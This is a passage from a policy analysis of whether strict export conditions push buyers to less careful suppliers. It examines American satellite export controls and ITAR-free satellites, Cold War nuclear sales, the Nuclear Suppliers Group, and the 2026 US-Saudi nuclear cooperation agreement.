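Suppose, with invented figures, that replacing the listed parts adds $2 million to the cost of a satellite and that a lost sale costs the manufacturer $20 million. Replacement then pays only if q, the chance of refusal, is above 10 per cent. For a Canadian customer, with refusals well below 1 per cent, the veto alone would not justify replacement, although long delays might. For a Chinese customer q is 100 per cent, so replacement clearly pays. Replacing nine listed parts out of ten would cut the paperwork but leave the veto in place, so a manufacturer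 that wanted to sell to China had to replace them all.

Money spent on a replacement can't be recovered, so relaxing the rule later would not bring back all the lost business. After the European Space Agency spent a year studying the effects of ITAR, a star tracker, which works out a spacecraft's orientation from the stars, was reportedly redesigned with French components instead of American ones. Companies told BIS that European parts developed to avoid American controls were now competing with theirs in the United States too.

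### Satellites sold as free of American controls

In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space, which later became part of Thales Alenia Space, began marketing satellites as "ITAR-free", meaning they contained no parts from the Munitions List. By early 2012 Thales Alenia had sold eight, and China had launched five of them, according to Reuters' *US squeezes French-led satellite maker over China* (2012).

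The known buyers fit the calculation above. In *Cablegate* (2008), the U.S. Embassy in Paris identified three of the satellites as Apstar 6, Chinasat 6B and Chinasat 9, all sold to companies in China or Hong Kong. SpaceNews reported that Hong Kong's APT Satellite later ordered another, Apstar 7, for $187.9 million to replace a satellite that Loral had built in the 1990s. The European operator Eutelsat chose a satellite without American parts for launch on a Long March. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier*, China's bid for that launch was as much as 40 per cent below Western ones. These buyers wanted a Chinese launch, so the ITAR-free line was mainly a response to Washington's refusal to allow one for any satellite with a listed American part.

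Some evidence suggests that the conditions drove away other buyers. The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* (2006) reports that the satellite operator Arabsat ordered two satellites from the European company Astrium in 2003 instead of from its usual supplier, Lockheed Martin, mainly because it feared licensing delays. Telesat Canada also chose Astrium after tiring of the paperwork. Intelsat did so in 2000 but bought from the American company Loral again in 2004, as part of a deal for Loral's own satellites. These cases come closest to supporting the claim that strict conditions backfire, since the buyers could have bought American satellites. However, the essay relies partly on conversations with satellite executives and doesn't compare the prices of the rival bids.

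The ITAR-free satellites turned out to contain controlled American parts. The State Department spent several years asking Thales Alenia for parts lists, but the company said French law stopped it from providing them. In January 2012 the department threatened to deny licences to the company's American suppliers. Thales Alenia dropped the ITAR-free label in August 2013, saying that some American suppliers had been wrongly classifying munitions parts as commercial or dual-use since about 2000, SpaceNews reported. This reversed the company's earlier accusation that Washington was adding ordinary components to the munitions list to block sales to China. The State Department accepted that any violations were the suppliers' fault.

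One of those suppliers, Aeroflex, agreed to an $8 million penalty, half of it suspended. Between 2001 and 2003 it had shipped to France 100 radiation-hardened chips customised for Thales Alenia's satellites. The satellites carrying them were launched from China, and the State Department said this had given China "a more reliable satellite capability", according to SpaceNews.

For about a decade, buyers and manufacturers acted as though Europe could build a competitive satellite without listed American parts, but the best-known attempt had failed to do so. The sales still went to Europe, and American technology reached Chinese launch sites without the US government's permission.

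### How much business American companies lost

The 2007 survey gives three measures of the American share of the world market, all of which fell after the 1999 change:

| Measure | Before the change | 1999–2001 | 2002–06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from making satellites of all kinds | 63% (1996–98) | 52% | 42% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–98) | 79% | 65% |
| The same, geostationary orbit only | 72% (1994–98) | 66% | 62% |

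The second measure fell by 19 percentage points and the third by only 10. The difference comes from large groups of satellites in low orbits, such as Iridium's, which American companies mostly built and launched in the late 1990s. The American share would have fallen once these were completed, whatever the export rules were, so geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the Equator, are the better guide to competitiveness.

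The timing also weakens the case for blaming the 1999 rule. Manufacturers record revenue in the year of launch, usually two or three years after the order and sometimes longer. Hoffner notes that many of the satellites counted in 1996–98 were therefore ordered in the early 1990s, when the State Department also controlled them. The figures for those years, supposedly a period of light regulation, largely reflect orders placed under munitions rules.

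The rule would affect new contracts sooner. American manufacturers won only 38 per cent of them in the first seven months of 2000, according to Via Satellite (2000). That is consistent with an early effect of the rule, but so few satellites are ordered in seven months that a handful of decisions could have produced the figure.

Estimates of lost sales vary even more, because they count different things:

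- The Air Force Research Laboratory and Department of Commerce put the loss at $2.35 billion for 2003–06, or $588 million a year. This adds up what companies across the whole space industry said they had lost through refusals, delays and licence conditions. It leaves out contracts they never tried to win.
- BIS put it at between $988 million and $2 billion for 2009–12, or roughly $250–500 million a year. Companies chose from ranges of values, and BIS added up the bottoms and tops of the ranges.
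- The Space Review essay estimated $2.5–6 billion between 1999 and early 2006. At least half of this was lost orders from China, and the rest was three to six other contracts that American companies had decided not to pursue.
- The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, put the loss to satellite manufacturers at $20.8 billion for 1999–2009, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *U.S. Lost Thousands of Jobs, Billions of Dollars Because of Export Law*. That is about $1.9 billion a year.

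The trade group's figure is about what American companies would have lost if export rules had caused the entire fall in their market share, since 21 percentage points of a world market of about $10 billion is $2.1 billion a year. The 2007 survey's figure is little more than a quarter of that. It is more believable, although it also relies on companies' own judgement of why they lost sales, and those companies wanted looser rules. The Commerce Department, which helped run both government surveys, stood to regain control of satellite exports if the rules changed.

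There were many other causes. The telecoms boom collapsed around 2000, Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt, and orders fell more for American manufacturers than for others. The State Department also blamed technical faults in American satellites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* (2001). European governments invested directly in their commercial satellite industry. European manufacturers introduced three new basic satellite models in the five years before the 2007 survey, while American manufacturers had introduced none since 1999.

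Exchange rates probably also contributed. The euro lost more than a quarter of its value against the dollar between its launch in January 1999 and late 2000, which made European satellites cheaper for buyers paying in dollars. Many satellites launched in 2002 and 2003 were ordered around then. The dollar later weakened, which should have helped American manufacturers' revenue later in the decade.

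### The rules relax, except for China

By 2012 the Departments of Defense and State had concluded that the munitions rules on ordinary communications satellites did nothing for national security. Buyers could get similar satellites elsewhere, and when they avoided American parts, Washington learned less about what other countries were building. Congress voted that December to let the president move satellites off the Munitions List. In May 2014 the State and Commerce departments published rules returning most commercial satellites and their parts to Commerce's control. State kept control of military and intelligence satellites and the most capable imaging ones. Certain parts on the Munitions List also left State's control once a manufacturer built them into a satellite under Commerce's rules, according to slides by Kevin Wolf, the Commerce official in charge of export controls.

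The new rules still barred any American content from going to China, however minor, even inside a foreign satellite. The reform therefore removed much of the burden from allied buyers but kept the ban that had created most of the demand for ITAR-free satellites.

The American share had recovered before any of this took effect. Hoffner finds that it was returning to its old level by 2009 and reached 69 per cent in 2013, higher than before the 1999 change. Hoffner concludes that the harm from ITAR-free satellites was overstated. That is probably right about the eight satellites, but the 69 per cent is weaker evidence than it seems because the revenue figures include satellites built for governments. A few expensive American military satellites could raise the share even if no foreign customers came back. The 63 and 42 per cent figures that critics of the rules often quoted have the same flaw.

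The effect of the reform itself is even harder to show. The United States exported $9.9 billion of satellites and spacecraft under Commerce's rules between June 2014 and the end of 2020, according to BIS's *The Fourth USML to CCL Regulatory Change*, but nobody knows how much it would have sold under the old rules. European manufacturers never stopped buying American parts altogether. Thales Alenia told Space Intel Report in April 2026 that American restrictions were "a risk, not a showstopper" and that it still spent more than $100 million a year in the United States.

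### Who gained the sales

Conditions on American satellites and parts cost American companies some business with friendly buyers, and small suppliers seem to have suffered most. But most of that business went to European companies whose governments also had export controls. Those governments treated commercial satellites as dual-use goods, much as Washington did before 1999 and after 2014. Telesat Canada's purchase from Astrium, like Peru's purchase of French fighters, benefited a seller from an allied country, and it did not obviously make the world less safe.

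The Europeans were less strict about China and would sell satellites for launch on Chinese rockets. Those sales gave China's launch industry money and experience. But the 1999 law was meant to stop American engineers from helping China improve its rockets, and they had no occasion to help when a European satellite involved no American company. A European sale was probably less likely to cause that harm than an American sale under the looser rules of 1996.

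China's satellite sales are the closest example here of a less careful supplier gaining from American conditions. According to the Space Review essay, China sold its DFH-4 model to Nigeria and Venezuela because those countries feared American export policy. The essay gives no evidence of what American or European companies had offered either country, and Venezuela's government was by then openly hostile to Washington. Chao's working group of former officials and industry executives thought the controls might have encouraged other countries to develop space technology when they would have been happy to keep using American components, but might also have slowed those countries down or raised their costs.

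Satellite makers had a strong incentive to design out American parts because one cheap component could put an expensive product under American control. AI chips are different, since they make up much of the cost of an AI data centre and buyers can't replace them with a slightly more expensive equivalent from an ally. The comparison is closer for licensing delays, which accounted for most of the lost sales in the 2007 survey, because buyers of AI chips complain about them too.

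## Nuclear sales to Iran, Brazil and India in the 1970s

Like the satellite buyers, governments that wanted nuclear technology in the 1960s and 1970s turned mainly to American allies. But several of those allies asked buyers for weaker guarantees than Washington wanted, and some of what they sold could help a government build a bomb.

### How a power programme can help a weapons programme

Natural uranium contains less than 1 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains the reaction in most reactors and in uranium bombs. Enrichment raises that share to a few per cent for a typical power reactor and to around 90 per cent for a bomb, and the same kind of plant can do both. Reactors also turn some of their fuel into plutonium, the other main bomb material. Reprocessing chemically separates this plutonium from the used fuel.

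A country with reactors can't make bomb material unless it also has an enrichment or reprocessing plant, and it may want the plant for that reason. The type of reactor matters too, because heavy-water reactors such as Canada's CANDU produce more plutonium than the more common light-water kind.

Safeguards are inspections and record checks meant to show that a country isn't diverting nuclear material to weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, carries them out. A seller can ask for safeguards only on the item it supplies, or for full-scope safeguards, which cover every nuclear facility in the buyer's country, including any the country built itself. Full-scope safeguards are much stricter because they also stop a buyer from copying an imported plant and running the copy in secret.

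Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, in return for help with civilian nuclear energy. Hiroshima for Peace explains that the treaty lets these countries enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel for peaceful purposes under safeguards. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, objects to suppliers adding further limits. A supplier that won't sell enrichment or reprocessing plants is holding the buyer to a stricter limit than the treaty sets.

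A civilian programme also trains engineers and gives them reactors to learn on. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that power programmes raise a country's technical capacity to make weapons, but that people overstate their link to proliferation.

### What easy terms did for India

In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), the political scientist Eliza Gheorghe used declassified records from several countries to trace how India bought its nuclear technology. India signed an agreement with France in 1951 and told other Western governments just enough about it to worry them. A British official feared that his country was "running a bad third to the French and the Americans". In 1955 Britain provided the design for India's first research reactor, which was better than the French offer and left India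 with more control.

India used the Soviet Union in the same way. In July 1955 Homi Bhabha, who ran India's atomic programme, visited Moscow just as the United States was arranging to set up a research reactor near Bombay. The Americans had already joined Canada in offering India a larger reactor, CIRUS, for which they supplied ten tons of heavy water. American officials feared that India would otherwise turn to Moscow, and thought selling would give them some say over how India used the technology. India refused to put its imports under IAEA safeguards and made separate, looser arrangements with each seller.

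India first produced plutonium in 1964 and tested a nuclear device in May 1974. The plutonium for the device came from CIRUS, a reactor supplied by Canada, and Gheorghe says India separated it with technology from the United States. Her evidence for the American contribution is weaker than for the Canadian one, because the study she quotes credits an American company only with variations in the design of India's separation plant.

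American officials in the 1950s acted on a version of the backfire claim. They sold to India on easy terms because they expected a rival to offer easier ones, and India used what it bought to make a bomb. This is evidence that R0, the harm from a sale without strict conditions in the break-even calculation, can be very high. But strict American terms might not have prevented the test, because France, Britain and Canada were also competing to sell to India.

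### Three buyers and a stricter Washington

American law already set minimum conditions for nuclear exports. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act requires the United States to make a nuclear cooperation agreement with a country before major nuclear exports to it. These 123 agreements contain terms meant to keep the exports out of military use, although *America's Nuclear Export Controls are Fundamentally Flawed* (Gilinsky and Sokolski, 2019) questions whether such terms are enough. An agreement allows trade but does not guarantee it. India signed one of the first in 1955 and still had to negotiate for the technology itself.

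After India's nuclear test, the United States tightened its own export terms and pressed other sellers to do the same. In 1975 it worked with the Soviet Union to set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries agree on common rules. President Carter wanted to strengthen the group and restrict sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants. Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act in 1978.

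Iran signed reactor contracts with West German and French companies while Washington was seeking a veto over reprocessing. These purchases fit the claim that strict conditions backfire, but Iran may have had other reasons for them. It was planning several reactors and may have wanted more than one supplier anyway. France also hoped to sell Iran enrichment or reprocessing technology, which Washington was trying to keep off the market, so Iran may have had reason to favour France even if Washington had dropped its demand for a veto.

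The contracts are even weaker evidence that Iran's choice made the world less safe. Iran could not have obtained bomb material from a German or French reactor without also acquiring a reprocessing plant. It did later obtain enrichment technology, but from Pakistan, which had never joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

Brazil made its agreement with West Germany in 1975, before the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted its guidelines in January 1976 and three years before the American act, so neither can have caused it. Brazil also doubted whether the United States would keep supplying reactor fuel. A buyer that expects to lose its fuel supply has reason to leave even a supplier that demands no safeguards, and a firm promise of fuel would do more to keep that buyer than weaker inspections would.

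Brazil's own ambitions probably mattered too. It wanted the full fuel cycle, from enrichment to reprocessing, and was seeking help from France, Israel, Japan, the United States and West Germany. If the United States would not sell the sensitive plants and West Germany would, Brazil was responding to a refusal, and looser conditions on American reactors would not have satisfied it. The dates fit doubts about fuel supplies and the desire for a full fuel cycle better than they fit a reaction to safety conditions. Brazil never built a nuclear bomb, and it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group after the Cold War.

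India's search for other fuel for its reactors at Tarapur was a different problem, because American companies had built India's first nuclear power stations and India couldn't easily replace them. Fuel gave Washington leverage over India, much as spare parts for F-16s gave it leverage over Turkey. Withholding the fuel would have threatened India's electricity supply but not its ability to make a bomb, because the plutonium for the 1974 test had come from the CIRUS reactor. For the same reason, a new fuel supplier would not have added much to that ability. The main safety question was whether the new supplier would insist on inspectors at Tarapur.

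The United States eventually made an exception for India, lifting its ban on civil nuclear trade without requiring India to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (Choi 2012, *Nuclear Supply Dynamics*). Choi attributes this to India's strategic and economic value, which suggests that large buyers can sometimes hold out until a supplier drops a condition they dislike.

### The French plants for South Korea and Pakistan

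South Korea began looking for a way to build a nuclear bomb after 1969, when President Nixon told American allies to do more for their own defence. It approached Canada for heavy-water reactors and France for a reprocessing plant. American intelligence analysts thought South Korea could have a weapon within ten years.

The United States first tried to draw South Korea away from the French offer by proposing a reprocessing centre that several countries would share. South Korean officials welcomed this because they now had two bids to play against each other. The Americans then pressed the sellers. France agreed to withdraw if it received compensation, and Canada warned that it would withhold its reactors unless South Korea gave up the French plant. The United States also threatened to stop funding the reactors it had already sold to South Korea and to end all nuclear trade with the country.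 By January 1976 the South Korean government was backing down, and the French deal collapsed that year.

South Korea did try another way to get material for a bomb. With American help, it built a laboratory that was not under safeguards, where scientists experimented with enrichment. They could not make enough material, and by 1981 the government had given up.

The case is good evidence that a supplier can stop a buyer from switching, but South Korea was unusually exposed to American pressure. It depended on the United States for protection and for money to build its reactors. A few years earlier, the United States had used better loans and political pressure to help defeat a British bid to build South Korea's first power reactors. Britain's terms were looser, and its reactors would have run on natural uranium, which would have made South Korea less dependent on American fuel.

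France also cancelled a reprocessing plant for Pakistan under American pressure, but Pakistan still built nuclear weapons. *Explaining the Path and Pace of Nuclear Weapons Programs* (Lisa Koch, 2014) dates the start of Pakistan's weapons programme to 1972 and finds that Pakistan decided to speed it up in 1975 and again in 1977. Pakistan produced highly enriched uranium in 1983, helped by smuggling networks. It did not produce plutonium until 1998, so losing the French plant may have delayed plutonium production for many years, but it did not stop Pakistan from enriching uranium.

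Pakistan is the hardest case for defenders of restraint. Its enrichment technology later reached North Korea and Iran, making it perhaps the least careful supplier of all. A critic could argue that a French plant under inspection would have been safer than a smuggled enrichment programme without inspectors, but Pakistan might have pursued both. Koch dates Pakistan's decision to accelerate the programme to 1975, before the Ford administration pressed France in August 1976 to abandon the sale. That pressure therefore can't explain the 1975 decision, though it may have contributed to the one in 1977.

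### Romania turns down a condition

Romania, one of Gheorghe's three case studies, fits the backfire claim better than any of the better-known buyers. In December 1967 the Soviet Union offered it a light-water power reactor on condition that Romania buy its fuel from Moscow and send the used fuel back. That would have left Romania with nothing to reprocess. Its leaders wanted to keep the option of building a bomb, so they turned to Western sellers instead.

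Canada offered terms so generous that the head of its reactor company asked, "Are we that desperate?!" It won the contract for five CANDU reactors, which would produce more plutonium than the Soviet design and leave the used fuel in Romania. This case has all four links in the backfire claim, although the careful supplier was the Soviet Union and the less careful one was Canada, a NATO member. The Soviet condition may still not have been decisive, since Moscow had been slow to answer Romania's earlier requests and Romania was already negotiating with several Western governments.

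Romania also wanted hot cells, shielded chambers where technicians can separate plutonium from used fuel. It negotiated with the American company General Atomics, but in 1978 bought them from a French company that offered a much lower price and less intrusive inspections. It is unclear whether the price or the inspections mattered more to Romania.

These substitutes gave Romania only part of what it had hoped for. Its scientists used the French equipment to extract plutonium in 1985, which Gheorghe calls a small step. The Canadian reactors were still unfinished in the early 1990s, after the fall of Romania's dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu. Romania also could not get fresh fuel for its research reactors because it had refused to let in IAEA inspectors. By 1996 more than 80 per cent of its nuclear programme's intended suppliers had left the business, according to a trade publication that Gheorghe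 quotes. The sale would probably have done more damage if the reactors had been ready on time.

### Gheorghe's theory of the nuclear market

Gheorghe divides the market into suppliers, buyers and "thwarters", her name for great powers that try to block dangerous sales. Suppliers mainly want market share. When there are many of them, a buyer can play one against another, or simply rely on each one's fear of losing business to the rest.

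Competition helps a buyer that wants a bomb in three ways, according to the theory:

1. Prices fall, which leaves more money for the weapons programme.
2. Sellers offer better products, such as larger reactors that produce more used fuel.
3. Sellers relax their rules, because one known for strict enforcement loses contracts to one that isn't.

To illustrate the buyer's advantage, Gheorghe uses the formula for the number of ways to choose r suppliers from n:

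n! / (r! × (n − r)!)

A buyer with ten possible suppliers can choose 210 different groups of four to set against each other. This number probably exaggerates the effect of each extra seller, because a buyer signs only a few contracts and two or three eager rivals may be enough to weaken the terms.

Great powers can stop this competition by organising suppliers into a cartel that agrees on what its members may sell and on what terms. This resembles Caverley's proposed arms cartel, but in Gheorghe's theory the cartel depends on relations between the great powers. It works best when one country dominates, though two great powers can still run a cartel if their rivalry is mild. When there are several great powers, or two bitter rivals, each has reasons to undermine the others and the rules weaken.

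To test this, Gheorghe identified the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants between 1939 and 2014. She then compared the number of suppliers and sales with the number of countries that acquired nuclear weapons.

| Period | Great powers | Suppliers' cartel | Countries that acquired nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–74 | Two, intense rivalry | None that worked | 7 |
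| 1975–90 | Two, milder rivalry | Nuclear Suppliers Group formed | 2 |
| 1991–2014 | One | Nuclear Suppliers Group strengthened | 1 (and South Africa gave its weapons up) |

The pattern fits the theory, but the numbers are small. At the early rate of seven new nuclear states in 30 years, we would expect 3.7 more between 1975 and 1990. If new nuclear states appear at random at a steady rate, there is about a 28 per cent chance of seeing two or fewer in that period. The evidence is stronger over the whole period from 1975 to 2014, when we would expect 9.3 at the early rate and only three appeared. The chance of seeing three or fewer is about 2 per cent. It rises to 10 per cent if we exclude the United States and Britain, which are not among the eight countries whose weapons programmes Gheorghe says the market helped.

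Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that American sanctions have worked since the late 1970s, but that selection effects hide their success. A country that never starts a weapons programme because it expects sanctions doesn't appear in a list of sanctioned countries. In the security studies forum ISSF, reviewers of a later book by Miller objected that the Nuclear Suppliers Group appeared at about the same time, which makes its effect hard to separate from that of sanctions. By contrast, Petrovics (2021), in *The Right Tool*, finds that some of the best-known coercive policies carry the greatest risk of backfiring, and that offers of lasting cooperation have the best prospects. Both could be right, since a threat that works may never have to be carried out, and would then barely show up in the data.

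Choi's study also suggests that fewer sellers are not always safer. Strong competition between Canada and the United States over India led them to weaken safeguards. But the Soviet Union, which had a monopoly in North Korea, was careless as well, because it trusted its political influence there and no other seller had a reason to watch the deal. In South Korea, where competition was moderate, the United States persuaded Canada to accept strict terms and held France back.

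Choi concludes that moderate competition is safest, because sellers then have both the means and the motive to check one another. The evidence for this is limited, since it comes from only one buyer at each level of competition. South Korea, unlike India, relied on American protection, which could explain much of the difference between them.

### How the Nuclear Suppliers Group aligned its members' terms

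The Nuclear Suppliers Group tried to keep buyers from turning to less careful suppliers by making other suppliers' terms as strict as Washington's. France and West Germany, which both stood to lose sales, opposed joining and agreed only after American and Soviet pressure. The 1976 guidelines called on members not to sell enrichment or reprocessing plants to countries that had none, and required intrusive IAEA inspections for any such sale that went ahead. Members could still sell reactors under safeguards, so a buyer that only wanted electricity had several suppliers to choose from.

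The group tightened its rules after 1991, when the discovery of a secret Iraqi weapons programme showed how much foreign suppliers had contributed to it. Members agreed to stop selling enrichment and reprocessing plants and to require full-scope safeguards on new exports. The few sales of sensitive plants since then have gone to countries that already had the technology.

In the break-even calculation, common terms reduce Ra, the harm when a buyer takes the rival's product. The first invented example had R0 = 10, Rc = 6 and Ra = 14, which gave a break-even share of one half. If the rival adopts some of the same safeguards and Ra falls to 11, more than four fifths of buyers would have to leave for the condition to do more harm than good. If Ra falls to 10 or less, the condition can't do net harm, however many buyers leave. Common terms should also reduce the number who leave, because a buyer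 that objects to inspections gains little by changing suppliers.

The arrangement covers only its members. India, Iran, Israel, Libya, North Korea and Pakistan stayed outside, though all could sell sensitive technology. Gheorghe argues that few buyers dared to deal with them, because the United States and other members would have immediately put pressure on any buyer. North Korea and Iran did buy from these suppliers, but they were already on such bad terms with Washington that they presumably had less to lose. China joined but has sold nuclear technology to Pakistan, despite the group's rule against selling to countries that have not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

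Choi's figures are another reason for caution. About 27 countries had tried to obtain enrichment or reprocessing technology, and nearly 80 per cent of them had imported at least the core components. Determined buyers had rarely failed to find a seller, though the count includes purchases from before the group existed, so it doesn't measure how well the rules worked.

Suppliers also need to keep selling some nuclear technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered civilian help to countries that agreed not to build nuclear weapons, and *Supply to Deny*, a 2020 article by Rebecca Davis Gibbons, argues that studies of the dangers of nuclear assistance overshadow its role in supporting nonproliferation. Canada's threat to withhold its reactors from South Korea worked because South Korea wanted them.

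### What a delay is worth

Koch's *Frustration and Delay* (2019) argues that restrictions on supply slow a weapons programme even when the buyer finds another route. If so, a count of buyers who switched understates what the restrictions achieved. Pakistan took eleven years from deciding to start its weapons programme to producing highly enriched uranium. Its smuggled enrichment programme was not a quick replacement for a French reprocessing plant, although it is unclear from those dates how long Pakistan would have taken with the plant.

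A delay can make up for a worse substitute, within limits. Suppose a buyer would be able to make a bomb throughout the next 30 years if it received the plant it wanted, and each of those years carries one unit of risk. A refusal that delays the buyer by eight years leaves 22 years of risk. If the buyer's new route is unsupervised and carries more risk per year, the refusal still reduces the total risk as long as the yearly risk rises by less than 36 per cent, because 22 × 1.36 is about 30. If the yearly risk doubles, the delay would have to be at least 15 years to make up for it.

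The usefulness of a delay also depends on what happens during it. South Korea's government gave up its weapons plans and Romania's government fell, but Pakistan kept going. R. Scott Kemp, a specialist in nuclear technology, argues that governments rely too heavily on restricting access to foreign equipment, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). Kemp considers it "misguided" to believe that most countries' ability to build a bomb depends on what they can buy abroad. If he is right, restrictions will cause shorter delays as more countries learn to make the equipment themselves.

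## The ban on enrichment in American nuclear agreements

The Nuclear Suppliers Group restricts what its members sell, but a buyer can still try to build its own enrichment plant. Since 2009 the United States has asked several buyers to give up that option too. Every 123 agreement already gives Washington a veto over enriching or reprocessing material that American companies supplied or that American equipment produced. Under the much broader gold standard, the buyer commits not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel at all, wherever the material and equipment come from.

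Members of Congress often use the term to cover a second demand, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). That demand is the Additional Protocol, which a country can sign with the IAEA on top of its ordinary safeguards. Ordinary inspections cover only places that hold nuclear material. Under the Additional Protocol, inspectors can also visit centrifuge workshops and uranium mines, and can ask to see sites the government hasn't declared. The IAEA counts 144 countries that have ratified one, far more than have accepted a ban on enrichment.

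### Why the Emirates accepted

The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment before it signed a nuclear agreement with the United States. In April 2008 its government renounced enrichment and reprocessing in a published nuclear policy and said it would buy fuel abroad. The Bush administration signed a 123 agreement with the Emirates in January 2009, and the Obama administration signed a revised one that May. The Emirates put the ban into domestic law in October, and the agreement took effect in December.

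The promise therefore required little of the Emirates, since it only turned their existing domestic policy into an international commitment. Taiwan is the only other partner to accept a complete ban, according to Adam Stulberg and Jonathan Darsey's *Turning Rivals into Frenemies* (2020), a memo for PONARS Eurasia, an academic network. Taiwan had no alternative, because no other major nuclear supplier will work with it. Neither case provides much evidence about a buyer that wants to keep the option of enrichment and has other sellers available.

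Ten days after the agreement took effect, the Emirates ordered four reactors for about $20 billion from a group led by the South Korean company KEPCO. A French group and a partnership of General Electric and Hitachi lost the bid. But the Korean reactor is based on an American design and contains American parts, so KEPCO needed the US government's consent to export it. French satellite makers had tried to escape this kind of control by replacing American parts, but KEPCO didn't, and the Emirates had already accepted the American terms. American suppliers got some of the work, and the US Export-Import Bank lent $2 billion to support it. All four reactors have been running since 2024.

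### Saudi Arabia holds out

Saudi Arabia seemed ready to follow a similar course in 2008, when it signed a memorandum with Washington in which it said it intended to buy nuclear fuel on the world market. But in 2023 its energy minister said that the kingdom planned to develop the "entire nuclear fuel cycle", including enriched uranium for export.

Saudi Arabia's stated reason for wanting to enrich is to use its own uranium, but a joint report by the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency called the known deposits "severely uneconomic" to mine. Security is the other likely reason. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, "we will follow suit as soon as possible". A government that wants to keep open the option of building a bomb would find the gold standard a heavy burden, much as Romania found the Soviet demand that it return its used fuel.

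Talks with Washington went on for more than a decade but stalled, according to the Arms Control Association, because the Saudis would accept neither the ban nor the Additional Protocol. Many people expected Russia or China to benefit. According to a 2018 Carnegie Endowment analysis, if Washington ceded the market, Moscow or Beijing would become "the primary stewards of Riyadh's nuclear ambitions", and both often tolerate weak assurances from their buyers. Saudi officials encouraged this worry by hinting that American terms might shut American companies out.

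Saudi Arabia signed nuclear cooperation agreements with both Russia and China. The state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation helped it look for uranium. Press reports said that Chinese companies had also helped build a plant to turn uranium ore into yellowcake, an early step toward fuel, but the Saudi government denied this. The kingdom invited Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies to bid for its first two power reactors. By late 2026 it had not ordered a reactor from any of them, and neither Russia nor China had supplied it with enrichment technology. Its only reactor is a small research reactor that an Argentine company built, and it has no fuel.

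The critics are right that American terms kept American companies off that list of bidders, but they were wrong to expect the Saudis to buy elsewhere. Other suppliers were available for years, and the Saudis didn't buy a reactor from any of them. Slow decisions at home and the high cost of reactors may explain some of the wait, since the kingdom could have ordered from France if it wanted to avoid Russia and China. It may also have wanted an American agreement for reasons other than electricity. Brookings noted that under President Biden the Saudis made civil nuclear cooperation a condition for normalising relations with Israel, which Washington badly wanted.

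### The 2026 agreement

The United States eventually gave way. In November 2025 the administration told Congress that the terms of its agreement with Saudi Arabia would not meet the gold standard, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*. The two governments signed a 123 agreement and a separate safeguards agreement in July 2026, as the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) announced.

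The agreement would last 30 years. Instead of banning enrichment, it sets out steps toward it:

1. The two governments spend two years studying whether enrichment and conversion in Saudi Arabia make commercial sense.
2. If the study supports it and both governments agree in writing, a plant there could enrich uranium to 5 per cent, enough for ordinary reactor fuel.
3. After a further study, the limit could rise to 20 per cent. Most of the work needed to reach weapons grade is done by that point.

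According to press reports, Americans would build and run the enrichment plant as a "black box", keeping Saudi staff away from the centrifuges. The Wall Street Journal reported that if the study's conclusion is against an American plant, Saudi Arabia could enrich uranium on its own or with another supplier after ten years. Two side letters that may contain these details remain secret.

The agreement would add some safeguards to those Saudi Arabia already has. The Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* notes that the kingdom has had ordinary safeguards since 2009 and gave up an exemption from most of their procedures in 2024. Under the agreement, the IAEA could also inspect "covered sites", where American and Saudi organisations work together, at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if inspectors were already there. Saudi Arabia would have to give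 the IAEA a ten-year plan for its fuel activities. But the extra inspections would not cover places where the Saudis worked alone, and inspectors would gain no right to visit undeclared sites. The new inspections would therefore guard fairly well against the diversion of American supplies but poorly against a secret plant, which is the danger the Additional Protocol was written to address.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright defended the agreements as upholding "the highest standards of nuclear safety and nonproliferation", PBS reported. In a document sent to Congress, the administration came closer to the claim that strict conditions backfire. It blamed "failed policies of inaction and indecision", which it said competitors had used to disadvantage American industry, according to PBS. But that complaint was about delay and lost business, and the competitors had not won the Saudi reactors.

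It is also uncertain whether American companies will win the reactor contracts. The plan is for AP1000 reactors from Westinghouse, an American company with Canadian owners, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The list of approved suppliers can include any company that both governments accept, although the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the deal as largely shutting out foreign competitors. In a November 2026 brief for senators, the Arms Control Association said that one side letter reportedly lets the Saudis use foreign companies that offer better terms. It also said that American reactors will probably cost more and take longer than Russian or Korean ones. The association is campaigning against the agreement, but builders' recent records support its claim about cost.

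President Trump sent the agreement to Congress in August. It takes effect after 90 days of continuous session unless Congress passes a resolution against it, which the president can veto. House Democrats introduced a resolution in September (Zengerle, *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*, 2026), and Senators Jeff Merkley and Edward Markey introduced another in October (Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). On 1 December the senators said they expected a vote within days. Their resolution was unlikely to win majorities in both chambers, according to the Express Tribune (*US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*, 2026), and AGSI expected the agreement to take effect later that month (*Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026).

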